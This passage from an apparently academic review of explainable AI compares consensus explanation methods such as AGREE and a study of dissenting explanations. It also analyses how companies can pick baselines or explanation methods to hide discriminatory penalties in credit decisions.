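| Abalone | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.98 | 4.93 |
| Car fuel use | 18.69 | 19.32 | 18.90 | 18.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Spam | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Liver disorders | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Glass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wine | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

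AGREE with case alignment beat the plain average on six datasets, tied on one and lost on one. It never beat the best single method, though nobody knows in advance which method that will be. Against each of the five individual methods, AGREE won on more datasets than it lost, so combining explanations may protect a user from choosing a method that performs poorly.

AGREE compares less favourably with using no weights, which ignores the explanations. Using no weights was better on three datasets, worse on two and equal on three. Many of the differences are also tiny. For example, the heart disease accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 30 patients, in which case AGREE and the best single method differ by one patient.

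Pirie and colleagues call this a test of fidelity to the model, but it compares the predictor's output with the correct outcomes, not the network's predictions. If a network relied on an irrelevant feature, an explanation that hid this would score better than one that revealed it.

An average can also depend on which methods are included. For the low-income applicant in the linear credit-score example, Vanilla Gradient and KernelSHAP rank income first, while Gradient times Input ranks years in the job first. Averaging the three puts income first. Adding Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, which duplicates Gradient times Input on this model, produces a tie. The combined ranking changes even though the added method gives no new information about the model. It also doesn't measure any of the quantities that the separate attributions measure.

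Neither consensus training nor AGREE shows that higher agreement brings higher faithfulness. Barr and colleagues' results allow a rough direct comparison, because BND selects explanations that resemble the others and ABC tests explanations on the model. Across the five datasets, the top-three lists from BND and ABC share 4 of 15 entries, while choosing three of the 13 candidates at random for each list would give about 3.5. The comparison is small and uses an unusual measure of resemblance, but it gives no sign that the explanations most like the others were the most faithful.

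### Keeping the disagreement

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, wanted to use conflicting explanations to make people less likely to accept a wrong prediction. They define a dissenting explanation as the explanation of a second model that makes a different prediction for the same input. Each explanation supports its own model's answer, so the conflict is between two models' predictions rather than between two methods explaining one prediction.

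The task was to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people paid to invent them. People working alone get at most about 62 per cent right. The main model, a linear classifier, was 87 per cent accurate, and the second, a small neural network, was 79 per cent accurate. Reingold and colleagues picked 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed, 8 of which the main model got wrong. They divided 178 participants into four groups, all of whom saw the main model's predictions:

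| Group | What participants saw besides the main prediction |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | Nothing |
| One explanation | Words supporting the prediction, chosen by LIME |
| Dissenting explanation | The same words, the second model's prediction, and words supporting it |
| Both sides of one model | The main model's words for and against its prediction |

Over-reliance was the share of the 8 wrong predictions that a participant accepted. It was significantly lower with dissenting explanations than with one explanation (p < 0.001), while overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Over-reliance was also lower than when participants saw both sides of one model (p = 0.009), so contrary evidence alone does not explain the effect. The results did not support the researchers' other hypothesis, that people are more likely to accept a wrong prediction with one explanation than with none.

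Participants who saw the second model's explanation also learned that this model had made the opposite prediction, and no group saw that prediction without the highlighted words. Knowing that another model disagreed may therefore have been enough to help them, even without the explanation.

The choice of reviews also favoured the technique. The main model was wrong on 40 per cent of the reviews in the study, compared with 13 per cent of reviews in general. When a model is wrong that often, people lose little by trusting it less. If a second model led people to doubt a system that was nearly always right, they might reject many correct predictions for every wrong one they caught.

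The study gives a reason not to hide conflicts between models from the people making the final decision. It provides little evidence on whether to show a user both LIME and KernelSHAP explanations for one prediction. The closest condition, which showed both sides of one model, was less effective, and LIME produced both sets of words.

### Choosing the explanation that suits the company

A company that explains its own decisions may have a reason to prefer one explanation over another. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this undermines post hoc explanations whenever the company and the person affected have opposing interests. A bank that faces a claim of discrimination, for example, gains from a misleading explanation, while a developer debugging a model does not.

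Their argument starts from the point that no explanation of a black box is uniquely correct. If many explanations are defensible, a company can deploy an accurate model and look for explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. The company doesn't have to falsify anything or exploit a bug in a particular method.

The choice of baseline could easily hide a penalty, even when the attributions are calculated correctly. Suppose a bank's model takes one point off every woman's score. If the reference group is half women and half men, a woman's Shapley value for sex is −0.5. If the bank compares her only with other women, the value is 0, because replacing her sex with the reference value changes nothing.

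In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe how a company can manipulate explanations without changing the data or the model. It can switch to another explanation method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random samples until it gets a convenient result. They suggest that a company might do this to avoid liability, promote its beliefs or increase profit.

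Most of their examples use counterfactuals, which are changes to an application that would have led to approval. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, one algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank could therefore decide whether its explanation mentions sex by choosing the algorithm. This shows that companies can select explanations in this way, but not how often they do.

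One reply is that companies should commit to an explanation method in advance. The commitment would have to cover the baseline, the masking rule, the number of samples and the random seed. It would stop a bank from choosing a different method for each applicant or rerunning LIME until a sensitive feature disappeared from the explanation.

Committing to a method in advance would not stop the bank from choosing a convenient one. For example, a rule that always compares applicants with others of the same sex would hide the penalty every time. The commitment is therefore useful only if a regulator or an independent auditor sets or reviews it.

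The US rules on credit refusals leave much of this choice to lenders. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered, but the rules do not require any particular method for selecting the reasons. The official guidance gives two examples, which compare the applicant either with people who just passed or with everyone who applied. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish such choices with a justification, so that others can challenge them.

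Another reply is to give people several explanations, so that the company would not choose which one they see. Goethals and colleagues cite research suggesting that loan applicants can benefit from this. But the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed tended to settle on whichever explanation they found most intuitive.

Requiring two methods to agree would be a weak safeguard, because a company that controls the model can influence both. Goethals and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers altered biased classifiers so that both LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. A company can also use consensus training to raise agreement for innocent reasons, so an auditor could not treat high agreement as evidence of honesty or of manipulation.

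An auditor with access to the model can avoid some of these problems by querying it directly. In the example of the one-point penalty, changing only a woman's recorded sex raises her score by one point, whichever baseline the bank prefers. This works only because the model uses sex directly. If it penalised part-time work instead, and most part-time applicants were women, the same query would show no effect, and the auditor would have to compare the bank's decisions for men and women.
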